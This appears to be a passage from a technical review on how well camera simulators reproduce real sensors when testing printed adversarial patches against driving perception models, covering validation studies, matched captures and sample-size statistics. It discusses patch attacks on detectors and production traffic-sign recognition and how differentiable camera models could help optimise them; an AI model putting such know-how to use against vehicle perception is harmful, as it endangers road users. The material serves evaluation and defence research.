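The sealed lens model shows where each ray leaves the lens without revealing the design. The researchers used it to trace 128,561 rays, then fitted polynomials to the results so that the ray tracer could use the polynomials in place of the lens. This simulated lens let through about 60% less light near the edge of the sensor than at its centre, but the real camera recorded about 70% less, so the simulation would have made an object near the edge about a third too bright. The researchers think the error arose because the simulation left out the tiny lenses, and they used the measured fall-off instead.

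The published colour curves also failed to predict the camera's raw colours. After the researchers corrected the curves for light and charge leaking between neighbouring pixels, the error was still 8.9%.

A sensor maker can share a model without publishing everything in it. The programme of AutoSens, an automotive imaging conference, lists a session in which the sensor maker OmniVision and the simulation company dSPACE present OmniVision's sensor models running in dSPACE's simulator, using pedestrian detection at dusk and at night as the example. The companies themselves describe the models as physics-based.

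### Checking the model with test charts

Laboratories usually measure sharpness by photographing a slightly tilted black-and-white edge. Because of the tilt, each row of pixels samples the edge at a different position, and combining the rows gives a detailed profile of the change from black to white. The slope of this profile shows how far the lens and sensor spread a thin line. The Fourier transform of the slope gives the modulation transfer function, the share of contrast the camera keeps in stripes of each width.

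Two standards cover much of the rest. EMVA 1288 is the reference for measuring the sensitivity, noise and dynamic range of image sensors and cameras, and EMVA requires compliant datasheets to report certain measurements. IEEE 2020-2024 is the first industry-wide image-quality standard specifically for automotive cameras, according to Image Engineering's *Automotive Camera Testing*, and its measures include contrast, dynamic range, flicker and sharpness. A plugin passes such a test if its simulated chart gives the same measurements as the real chart.

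Lyu, Goossens and colleagues built a Cornell box, a small room with coloured walls used as a test scene in computer graphics, and compared the Pixel 4a's raw images of it with simulated ones. The simulated blur matched the measured blur to within a few percent, in and out of focus. In 500 small uniform areas, noise rose similarly with brightness in both sets of images. The colours also agreed well in a second experiment with 576 views of colour patches, though they scattered more than noise alone would explain.

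An earlier test by the same group, *Validation of image systems simulation technology using a Cornell Box* (Lyu, Kripakaran and colleagues, 2021), was less strict. The group adjusted the simulated focus until it matched the measurements, so the match in sharpness was partly a result of fitting. They report that brightness and noise agreed to within a few percent, about as closely as two cameras of the same model do. They mainly compared uniform areas near the centre of the image and did not expect individual pixels to match. These conditions differ from those of adversarial tests, where the pattern is far from uniform and a roadside patch is rarely near the centre.

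Chen and colleagues calibrated their model against an industrial camera with a 5-millimetre lens.

| Stage | Result after calibration |
|---|---|
| Focus blur | 18% mean error in blur length, 58% at worst |
| Motion blur of a spinning disc | at most 7.8% error |
| Exposure | mean errors of 0.049 (red), 0.063 (green) and 0.107 (blue) |
| Noise | imprecise, adjusted by eye |

The noise model assumes that measurements at different settings fall on one line, but they did not. The researchers therefore calibrated the model at a single setting, then compared the simulated images with real photographs.

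An 18% error in blur width can substantially change the contrast of fine texture. If the correct Gaussian blur would leave 50% of the contrast in a set of stripes, a blur 18% too wide leaves 38%, and one 18% too narrow leaves 63%. A car's outline would look nearly the same in all three images.

### Do detectors respond alike?

*Validating Camera Sensor Models for Virtual Testing of Vision Systems* (Ulreich, Funk Drechsler and colleagues, 2026) compares CARLA's default camera with a real one. The researchers photographed standard image-quality charts, built a precise digital copy of a driving scene and fitted an improved camera model to the real camera. They report that the new model was 85.16% better than the default in its response to light and 112.73% better in Michelson contrast. Michelson contrast is the difference between the brightest and darkest values divided by their sum. The 112.73%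 figure is hard to interpret, since an error cannot shrink by more than 100%.

They also ran a neural network on images of a standard pedestrian target at distances from 5 to 100 metres. CARLA's default camera made the network overconfident compared with both the real camera and the improved model. Default CARLA frames could therefore make an attack that hides pedestrians look too weak, because the pattern has to lower a confidence that is too high. If the default camera also keeps the pattern too sharp, that error would make the attack look too strong, and an experiment with an unpatched target cannot show which error is larger.

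The ISETAuto studies instead test whether a detector trained on simulated images can find cars in real ones. *Neural Network Generalization* (2019) simulated the MT9V024, a sensor designed for automotive machine vision, from its specifications. *ISETAuto* (2021) reports that the group had already tested how well such training carries over to four real driving datasets, including KITTI and Cityscapes, and adds a comparison with Waymo data. According to Lyu, Goossens and colleagues, networks trained on these simulations detected cars in real images almost as well as networks trained on real images, and better than networks trained on renders without a correct model of the lens and sensor.

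Elmquist and colleagues argue that a simulator for testing, unlike one for training, must cause the same errors as reality, even in a network that works only under narrow conditions. In their cone experiment, detectors trained on most of the simulated variants scored 0.1 to 0.3 differently on real images, on a scale from 0 to 1. They considered this gap too large to inspire confidence. Using a neural network to make the whole render look like a photograph helped more than any change to the camera model, which suggests that scene appearance accounted for more of the gap than the camera did.

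The finding that noise hardly matters comes from a test with noise of only about 2.5 of 255 brightness levels, similar to a camera in good light. In the night example with 36 electrons at white, the noise in white areas would be around 20 levels before denoising if the camera brightened the picture fully.

### Commercial plugins

NVIDIA has published a validation of the cameras in DRIVE Sim, its driving simulator built on Omniverse. Its engineers photographed calibration charts with 12 real cameras, recreated the laboratory in the simulator and compared the results. The largest lens error was 0.58% of the field of view, for the front fisheye camera. Corresponding points in the real and simulated images were 1.4 pixels apart on average in the slow, accurate rendering mode and 1.62 pixels apart in the real-time mode. NVIDIA concludes that the simulation is at least as accurate in these respects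 as a second real camera.

These figures come from the vendor, NVIDIA, and mainly show that objects appear in the right place. To test colour, its engineers averaged the pixels in each patch of a colour chart, which removes noise. They also scaled the values to one reference patch, which can hide errors in overall brightness and white balance. The published results include no measurements of noise or sharpness, and NVIDIA left tests with perception models for later.

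monoDrive's *Camera*, the documentation of another commercial simulator, lists a colour-filter setting that accepts any two-by-two pattern of red, green, blue and clear pixels, including RCCC. The software applies it in the client program that receives the images, which suggests that it works on rendered colours and not on electrons. Noise has a single Gaussian control, zero in the example settings, and the documentation does not link it to light or exposure. The example exposure times run from 0.5 to 1.4 milliseconds, so the patch in the earlier worked example would smear by at most 0.3 pixels. At CARLA's 20-millisecond night limit, it would smear by 4.5. The documentation lists no rolling-shutter or compression setting and gives no comparison with a real camera.

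### Computing time

Physically accurate rendering can be slow. Lyu, Goossens and colleagues needed 15 hours on a 40-core processor to render one image of the Cornell box at the phone's full resolution of 12 megapixels. They estimated that it would take about 1.5 hours on an Nvidia 3080 graphics card. If the time depends only on the number of pixels, a 1,920 by 1,080 frame would take about 15 minutes on that card. Repeating the camouflage test with 1,440 viewing directions would then take about 15 days for one pattern.

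Once the ray tracer has computed the light in a scene, a researcher can try many sensors on it without tracing again. Liu and colleagues also render each scene separately for the sky, headlights, streetlights and other lamps, then add the results in different proportions to turn day into night. But a new pattern or viewpoint needs a new render, so optimising a pattern this way over thousands of steps would be impractical.

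*DiffPhysCam* uses a faster ray tracer designed for robot simulation and runs most of its camera stages on the graphics card. These stages are also differentiable, so a program can calculate how a small change in the scene alters the final image. An attacker could use this to optimise a pattern through a model of the target camera. The method by Xu and colleagues avoided this by treating the camera as if it changed nothing.

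### Scenes rebuilt from photographs

A newer type of simulator builds its scenes from photographs using Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many soft, coloured blobs and adjusts them until their rendered image matches the photographs. The results can look very realistic, but they contain the effects of the camera that took the photographs. According to Chen and colleagues, such methods usually assume a pinhole camera and treat the photographs as direct measurements of light, which ignores focus blur and changes in exposure.

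The recording camera's blur then becomes part of the scene. In the earlier example, a 10-millisecond exposure left stripes that repeat every 5 pixels with 70% of their contrast. If every photograph had this blur, the stripes on the reconstructed patch would also have about 70% of their contrast, and a virtual camera with the same exposure would cut this to 49%. Fitting one scene to many photographs averages out noise, so 16 views of a surface reduce it to about a quarter of its level in a single photograph. The reconstruction also keeps the recording camera's tone curve and clipped highlights.

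*Cam2Sim* (2026) adds Gaussian splatting to CARLA so that the simulator's camera images resemble an original recording. A camera-based driving model completed every run in the augmented simulator and consistently failed in ordinary CARLA. Realistic appearance can therefore determine whether a driving model works, but the test reproduced the look of the recording and did not simulate a different camera.

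Some camera effects can be added to a reconstruction. *Unified Sensor Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) renders rolling-shutter cameras from Gaussian scenes, which requires only the timing of each row. Other methods estimate aperture, focus and exposure time while they rebuild the scene. Chen and colleagues point out that the resulting reconstruction remains tied to the method's own camera model.

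Converting photographs to another sensor's colours is harder because they contain only three values per pixel. The two orange inks described earlier would have the same red value in daylight photographs, so no later calculation could tell them apart under a street lamp. Such differences between sensors affect detectors. *RAWild* (2026), a paper on detection in raw images, names bit depth, colour sensitivity and exposure as the differences that stop one detector from working across cameras.

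### From ordinary objects to adversarial patterns

The validation studies described here used test charts, cars, cones and a pedestrian target, none of which carried an adversarial pattern. Their results may not extend to patches, partly because denoising treats strong edges and faint texture differently. A plugin with the wrong denoising filter could still reproduce the sharpness of a test edge and pass the chart test, yet give the detector a pattern that the real camera would have smoothed away.

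Detectors are usually confident about ordinary objects, so agreement between the plugin and the real camera on those objects can also hide small errors. Suppose a detector's confidence in a bare sign is 0.95 under the real camera and 0.94 under the plugin. With a patch on the sign, the same plugin error might produce 0.45 under the real camera and 0.55 under the plugin. With a detection threshold of 0.5, the attack would succeed on the road but fail in the simulator.

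*Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) assesses a simulator's accuracy relative to a fixed perception system. It compares real KITTI frames with synthetic copies for three models, which predict steering, drivable area and lane lines respectively. An adversarial patch introduces a further difference, because it is optimised to exploit features that the model may hardly use on an ordinary sign.

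When Wei and colleagues compared real cameras, AdvPatch sometimes worked on the Canon but never on the iPhone. The detector's confidence in people without patches varied little between devices, so if one camera had been a simulation of the other, it would have seemed accurate in a test on people without patches.

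## Do matched real captures show how much of the difference is due to the camera?

A matched capture pairs a real photograph with a render of the same scene from the same camera position, so it can test a simulator on the patterned object itself. Yuan and Zhang's comparison is probably the closest published test of this kind for printed patches. Its overall success rates were nearly equal, at 45.26% in the photographs and 45.96% in the renders, but the results differ most beyond three metres, where a car sees most road signs. The camera is only one of several differences between the photographs and the renders, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

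### How the pairs were made

Yuan and Zhang photographed three road signs and four everyday objects, such as a laptop and a binder, from many sides with no patch attached. They then rebuilt each scene with Gaussian splatting. They used one of the views to optimise a patch intended to make a Vision Transformer (ViT), a type of image classifier, give the object a wrong label they had chosen.

They then put the digital patch into the rebuilt scene. Their program recoloured the blobs on the object's surface and added many smaller ones to reproduce the patch's fine pattern. It kept the new blobs close to the surface so the patch would look attached from every side, and it penalised changes elsewhere in the scene.

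They compared renders of this scene with photographs of the printed patch taken from matching camera positions. They ran both sets of images through the classifier they had used to design the patch.

They also tried a simpler method, in which a program warps the flat patch to match the viewing angle and pastes it onto a render of the bare scene. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

| Distance | Angle from head-on | Photographs | Patch built into the scene | Patch pasted on |
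|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 1 m | under 15° | 62.57 | 58.55 | 50.02 |
| under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22 | 31.71 | 57.66 |
| under 1 m | over 45° | 0.19 | 0.00 | 59.85 |
| 1–3 m | under 15° | 60.71 | 63.74 | 44.47 |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96 | 53.40 | 47.19 |
| 1–3 m | over 45° | 66.89 | 61.63 | 55.60 |
| over 3 m | under 15° | 24.70 | 42.17 | 13.89 |
| over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24 | 34.79 | 8.33 |
| all | all | 45.26 | 45.96 | 51.72 |

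### Errors that cancel

Yuan and Zhang measure agreement as 100% minus the difference between the two success rates, which gives 99.30% overall. Average success rates can match this closely even if the renders are wrong at every distance. For example, if 80 of 100 pairs were close-ups in which the renders put the success rate 4 points too low, and 20 were distant views in which they put it 16 points too high, the errors would cancel and the measure would show 100% agreement.

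The difference between photographs and renders averages 6.3 points when each of the eight groups counts equally, but it is only 0.70 points for all images together. The renders gave too high a rate in both groups beyond three metres, by 17.5 and 14.6 points, and too low a rate in three of the closer groups.

The overall difference of 0.70 points mostly describes close views. If the eight groups contain all the pairs, at most about 30% of the pairs can lie beyond three metres. The closer groups are never more than 5.3 points too low, so a larger share of distant pairs would push the overall difference above 0.70 points. A car at 54 km/h covers the last three metres before a sign in a fifth of a second, so nearly all its views of the sign fall in the two groups beyond three metres, where agreement is worst.

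Equal success rates can also hide disagreement about individual images. An attack that succeeds in 45 of 100 photographs and in 45 of the 100 matching renders may not succeed in the same pairs. If the successes were unrelated, the photograph and the render would give the same outcome in only about half of the pairs. The useful result of a matched comparison is the number of pairs in which the attack succeeds in both images, only the photograph, only the render, or neither. The published comparison gives rates for each group but not these counts.

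### Is the gap beyond three metres due to the camera?

The renders overstate the attack's effectiveness at long range, as would be expected if camera effects were missing. A lens, a colour mosaic and noise reduction all remove fine detail, and a distant patch has less of it than a near one. However, Yuan and Zhang suspect that the difference comes from the low pixel count and errors in the reconstruction and camera positions.

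The simulated success rate depends heavily on how the patch is rendered. Both rendering methods used the same rebuilt scene, and neither modelled a camera. For nearly head-on views beyond three metres, the attack succeeded in 42.17% of renders with the patch built into the scene, 13.89% of renders with the patch pasted on, and 24.70% of photographs. The two methods therefore differ by 28 points, more than the 17.5 points between the built-in patch and the photographs. We could attribute those 17.5 points to the camera only if we knew that the rendered patch was otherwise correct.

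The renders were probably too inaccurate to show the effect of sensor noise in good light. At the original viewpoint, the rendered patch differed from the digital pattern by 0.101 on average, and the render of the bare scene differed from the photograph by 0.137. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, these are errors of about 26 and 35 levels out of 255, roughly ten times the sensor noise in the earlier example of a camera in good light.

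The background of each render is rebuilt from photographs, so it keeps the recording camera's effects. The patch comes from a digital file, so it has neither those effects nor the colours of the printer's ink. The difference between a photograph and its matching render therefore comes from printing as well as from the camera.

The groups may also contain different objects. At angles over 45 degrees, the attack succeeded in 0.19% of photographs taken from under one metre but in 66.89% of those taken from between one and three metres. Moving the camera back should not help a patch that much, so the close group more likely consists mostly of objects on which the patch failed. The gap at long range could likewise come from one or two objects, perhaps the road signs.

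Two features of the study would tend to make the camera's contribution small. First, according to the appendix, the patch optimisation included blur, random noise, JPEG compression at qualities from 30 to 100 and shrinking to as little as 60% of the original size. Second, image classifiers usually work on small pictures, often 224 by 224 pixels. Shrinking a 3,000-pixel-wide photograph to that width averages about 13 by 13 camera pixels into each pixel the classifier receives, which removes most of the noise and colour-mosaic errors. A detector that runs on full-resolution frames could be more sensitive to camera effects.

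The appendix does not give the camera model, exposure time or lighting of the photographs, so nobody can calculate how much blur or noise they contained. Yuan and Zhang list motion blur, lighting, print defects and sensor-specific processing among the factors they did not study. They treat the photographs as a calibration step and base their later conclusions on near and medium distances, where the agreement was best.

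In one of those later experiments, the pair optimised patches in one rebuilt scene and tested them on the same type of object in another, for example on a different book. Success fell almost to the level without a patch, although every image was a render and the camera had not changed. This was a targeted attack, which has to produce one particular label, and attacks that only need to hide an object may depend less on the scene. Still, an experimenter who optimises a patch in a CARLA street and photographs it in a real one could lose most of the effect through the change of scene alone and mistake that loss for a camera effect.

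### A billboard in CARLA and a poster in the street

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues tested adversarial billboards in digital pictures, in CARLA and on a real street. The billboards targeted segmentation networks, which assign a class such as road, car or building to every pixel. A successful attack lowers the network's mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, intersection over union is the number of pixels that the prediction and the correct answer share, divided by the number of pixels in either. The mIoU is the average over all classes.

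The table compares patches pasted into real street photographs with patches on a billboard in one CARLA scene. A random pattern served as the control, and the team optimised patches with and without expectation over transformation (EOT).

| Network | Photographs: random | without EOT | with EOT | CARLA: random | without EOT | with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
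| BiSeNet | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| DDRNet | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Without EOT, the pasted patches lowered mIoU by 0.16 to 0.24 compared with a random pattern. On the CARLA billboard, patches made the same way lowered it by at most 0.02. No physical camera recorded either kind of patch, so the attack weakened because of the move into a three-dimensional scene, with its changing angles, distances and light. The networks and images also differed, because the team had retrained the networks on CARLA frames. An experimenter who compared only a pasted patch with a printed one might have attributed the whole difference to the printer and camera.

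For the street test, Nesti and colleagues drove through their city with an action camera on the dashboard, collected 1,000 images and optimised a patch on them with EOT. They printed the patch as a 1 by 2 metre poster. In the published example, the poster made ICNet mislabel a large area around it, while a random poster did not. Parts of the image far from the poster were unaffected, and the attack weakened with distance. The paper shows pictures of the outcome but reports no mIoU for the street test.

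The outdoor test differed from the simulated one in several ways besides the camera. The CARLA billboard measured 3.75 by 7.5 metres, 14 times the area of the poster, so the poster has to be 3.75 times closer to fill as much of the frame (for example, 8 metres away instead of 30). The CARLA test used networks retrained on simulated images, and the street test used a network trained on real ones. The patches also differed because the team made the poster's pattern from the street images. Nesti and colleagues state that they did not study the transfer from CARLA to the real world, and their results cannot be used to measure it.

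They also explain why such tests are hard to run. The network has to work well without a patch at the chosen street corner, and traffic there must not endanger the team. Large rigid prints are expensive, and the weather changes during the day.

### Tests with vehicles and commercial cameras

By contrast, recent tests with real vehicles use real cameras, sometimes those of production cars, but there are no renders of the same views.

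*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) comes closest to testing the systems that most simulated tests are meant to represent. It reports successful attacks on the sign recognition of two leading production brands, using patches that look like logos or graffiti but that a car recognizes as a particular traffic sign. The lens, sensor and processing are those of a car on the road, but the manufacturer's recognition model is secret, so a researcher cannot run it on renders. If a patch works in CARLA against an open-source detector and fails in the car, the cause could be the camera or the different model.

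*Beyond Crash* (2026) attacks a driving model with a series of patches, which this test displayed on a phone screen in front of a physical vehicle whose software the researchers could control. Although the vehicle was instructed to go straight, the patch for "left" turned the steering 20.5 degrees to the left on average, and the patch for "right" turned it 13.1 degrees to the right. The attack completed its sequence in both test environments, which *Beyond Crash* credits to varying brightness, contrast, size and blur while optimising the patches. Because lighting, camera noise and the switch from paper to screen all changed together, the test shows that the attack survived the combination but doesn't measure how much the camera weakened it.

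Runs with and without a patch can differ in other ways even when the camera is the same. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* used the same vehicle, phone and pedestrian in its 7 km/h car test, but acknowledges that background, weather, light and relative position may have differed between runs. D'Urso and colleagues avoided much of this by keeping their small vehicle and the sign stationary, but the detector's confidence in the bare stop sign still varied irregularly with distance: 0.78 at 0.30 metres, 0.71 at 0.38, 0.85 at 0.45, 0.79 at 0.60 and 0.90 at 0.90. These swings are larger than many of the patch effects they measured, so a render that matched the real camera at one distance might match it poorly at the next.

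Changes in lighting also make the camera's effect hard to isolate, because they affect both the scene and the camera. *AdvReal* (2025) tested clothing printed with adversarial patterns against a person detector, at three distances and in good and poor light, with 111 photographs per pattern. At four metres, one of its own patterns succeeded in 97% of photographs in good light and 34% in poor light. T-SEA, an older pattern, went from 81% to 98%. In poor light, a camera exposes for longer, amplifies more noise and denoises more strongly. But poor light also changes the cloth's colours and shadows, and makes people harder to detect. The published success rates for the two lighting conditions don't include plain clothing, so part of T-SEA's rise could come from people the detector would have missed anyway.

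Even when a team compares a simulator with reality, it may have to guess what caused the gap. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) moved a camouflage from CARLA to a 1:18 model car covered with printed film. Against three groups of models, the real camouflage succeeded in 65.71%, 72.76% and 70.63% of cases, less often than in simulation. The paper attributes the decline mainly to the CARLA scenes, which did not match the place where the car was photographed. That is plausible, given what happened to patches in the wrong rebuilt scene, but the film, the scale of the car and the camera also differed from the simulation.

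Other studies lack the numbers for even this comparison. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests patches on trucks in CARLA and printed patches in real scenes, but gives only example pictures of both. Woo and Lee describe footage of one site from about 40 metres up and of another from a drone at about 60 metres, so both site and height differ.

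### Adding one camera effect at a time

A better experiment would change the camera in small steps and hold everything else constant. The experimenter first prints the patch, measures the printed colours and uses them in the render, so that colour changes from printing do not count as camera effects. Markers at surveyed positions give the camera's location for each photograph, and measurements of the light let the renderer reproduce its direction and strength. Photographs of test charts supply the camera's distortion, blur, noise and exposure behaviour. These must be separate from the test photographs, because a camera model tuned to the test photographs would match them even if it were wrong.

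The program then renders a clean frame for every camera position and adds the effects one after another, in the order they arise in a camera. It runs the same detector on each version, then on the real photographs. The detector needs a viewable picture, so the program applies one standard tone curve at each stage before the one that adds the camera's own processing.

Each stage needs two unpatched controls, the bare sign and the sign with a plain grey square the same size as the patch. The figures below are invented to show how to read the results, and give the percentage of frames in which the detector misses the sign.

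| Image | With the patch | With a grey square | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean frame | 60 | 5 | 55 |
| Lens distortion and focus error added | 56 | 5 | 51 |
| Motion blur and rolling shutter added | 47 | 6 | 41 |
| Exposure, clipping and noise added | 43 | 9 | 34 |
| Image signal processor (ISP) and compression added | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Real photograph | 35 | 12 | 23 |

The difference between the two columns is the part of the attack that depends on the pattern. It falls by 32 points, from 55 in the clean frames to 23 in the photographs. The modelled camera effects account for 25 of those points, including 10 from motion blur and rolling shutter, and the other 7 are unexplained. Without the grey square, the loss would appear to be only 25 points, because the camera makes the sign harder to detect as well as weakening the pattern.

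The unexplained remainder combines errors in the scene with errors in the camera model, and it can be misleadingly small because these errors can cancel. If the rendered light makes the patch 10 points too weak and the camera model leaves out an effect that would weaken it by another 10 points, the final frames will match the photographs despite both errors. A close match therefore means more if it holds across several distances, lighting conditions and patterns.

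The size of each step depends on the order in which the program switches the effects on. Suppose the attack succeeds in 60% of clean frames, 40% with blur alone, 45% with noise alone and 35% with both. If blur is added first, it seems to lower the success rate by 20 points and noise by only 5. If noise is added first, it seems to lower the rate by 15 points and blur by 10. Both orders are valid, so the experimenter can run both and average them, which gives 15 points for blur and 10 for noise, or can report each effect's contribution when it is the only one and when it is the last one added. Whichever effect is switched on first, the program should still compute the active effects in the camera's order, with blur before noise.

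### Changing only the real camera

Real photographs can answer some of these questions without a simulator. If the patch, sign and light stay in place and only the camera changes, any difference in success comes from the camera. Wei and colleagues did roughly this with their six cameras and phones, but each device differed from the others in several ways at once. An experimenter could instead change only one camera property.

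Two identical cameras side by side on the same car can isolate the effect of motion blur. One exposes for 0.1 milliseconds. The other exposes for 10 milliseconds through a grey filter that passes 1% of the light. Both sensors collect the same number of electrons, so the noise is similar and the images differ only in blur and a slight colour cast, which can be corrected with a colour chart. If the cameras are 10 centimetres apart, their viewing angles to a patch 20 metres away differ by only 0.3 degrees.

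To measure the effect of noise on the patch, the experimenter keeps the camera and scene still, averages 16 raw frames and processes the result like a single frame. The average has a quarter of the noise, with the same lens, exposure and ISP settings, so the experimenter can compare the detector's results on single and averaged frames. To measure the effect of the ISP, the experimenter can run the same raw frame through two processors, as in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*. For clipping, the experimenter only needs to lock the exposure and change the strength of the light, as Schack and colleagues did indoors.

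A second, much better camera can help to separate the effects of the scene from those of the driving camera. If it records, say, three times as many pixels per degree and the experimenter averages many still frames, the picture has very little noise, blur or colour error once shrunk to the driving camera's resolution, so it approximates a clean frame of the real scene. Differences between this picture and the render are then mostly due to the scene, the print and the light, while differences between it and the driving camera's picture are mostly due to the driving camera. The method works only for parked vehicles, and both photographs need the same colour balance and tone curve.

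### Filming a display

Another way to hold the scene constant is to show the clean render on a screen and film it with the real camera, which adds its own lens blur, noise and processing to a picture whose exact content is known. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* used a monitor this way to compare processors and lenses. The screen first needs calibration, so that each stored value produces a known amount of light and each pixel of the render lands at a known place in the camera's frame.

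A screen adds its own errors, including defocus and moiré. The driving camera in the earlier worked example, with a focal length of 2,000 pixels and its focus fixed at 6 metres, would blur a monitor 1 metre away by 5 pixels. At 3 metres the blur is 1 pixel, but the screen has to be 2.9 metres wide to fill the frame. Each camera pixel then covers 1.5 millimetres of the screen. If the screen's own pixels are about that size, the two pixel grids interfere and produce moiré, which could disturb an adversarial pattern.

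A second problem is that monitors are much dimmer than sunlit scenes. White paper that reflects 80% of direct sunlight, at 100,000 lux, has a luminance of about 25,500 candela per square metre, while an ordinary monitor reaches perhaps 300. The monitor is about 85 times dimmer, so an exposure of 0.1 milliseconds in the street becomes 8.5 milliseconds in front of the screen. Many screens also flicker, which a rolling shutter can record as stripes.

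Filming a display works badly for moving scenes, because a screen that refreshes 60 times a second shows a series of still pictures. The example patch, moving at 225 pixels per second, would jump 3.75 pixels at each refresh, and a 10-millisecond exposure would record one sharp copy or two overlapping ones instead of a continuous smear. A flat screen also has no depth, so near and far objects are equally in focus, and its three colours of light cannot reproduce the spectrum of a street lamp on ink. Filming a display is therefore most useful for studying noise, demosaicing, denoising and compression in scenes without motion. The footage should include the bare sign and the grey square so that the screen's artefacts affect these controls too.

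### How many captures are enough?

A success rate from a small number of photographs is uncertain. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* in each of *n* independent photographs, the 95% interval extends on either side of the measured rate by about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 100 photographs and a success rate of 35%, the margin of error is 9.3 points, so the true rate could plausibly be between 26% and 44%. For 37 photographs, roughly the number that *AdvReal* used for each pattern at each distance, the margin is 15 points.

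Comparing two rates is harder because both are uncertain. If the true success rates are 45% in renders and 35% in photographs, an experiment with unrelated views needs about 370 images of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Matched captures need fewer because most pairs agree, and only the pairs that disagree contribute to the difference. If *b* is the share of pairs in which the attack succeeds only in the render, and *c* the share in which it succeeds only in the photograph, the difference between the success rates is *b* − *c*, with a standard error of

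$$\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If *b* is 13% and *c* is 3%, the difference is again 10 points, but about 120 pairs are enough. This is the practical reason to match camera positions carefully and to publish the counts of disagreeing pairs.

These formulas assume that the photographs are independent, which frames from one drive are not. At 54 km/h and 20 frames per second, a car that approaches a sign from 50 metres to 5 metres records 60 frames in 3 seconds. They all show the same print in the same light, and consecutive frames differ by only 75 centimetres of travel. If one drive yields *m* frames and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two of its frames, *K* drives are worth

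$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent frames. With 10 drives, 60 frames each and a correlation of 0.5, the 600 frames count as about 20. The interval around a 35% success rate is then 21 points on either side, whereas the formula for independent photographs would suggest 4.

The same caution applies to Yuan and Zhang, whose roughly 2,100 images come from seven scenes. If outcomes within a scene had a correlation of only 0.1, those images would give about as much information as 70 independent ones, and the interval around a success rate of 45% would extend about 12 points on either side. Pairing photographs with renders reduces the uncertainty in the difference between them, but an error in rebuilding one scene affects all of its roughly 300 pairs.

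A higher frame rate does not solve the problem. If frames from the same drive have a correlation of 0.5, a drive never gives more information than two independent frames, however many the camera records, so matching 100 independent photographs takes about 50 drives. The drives are most informative if the conditions that frames within a drive share change from one drive to the next, which the experimenter can achieve by using fresh prints, remounting the patch and the camera, and driving on different days. The clean and processed renders have to follow the same plan, with the light measured again for each drive.
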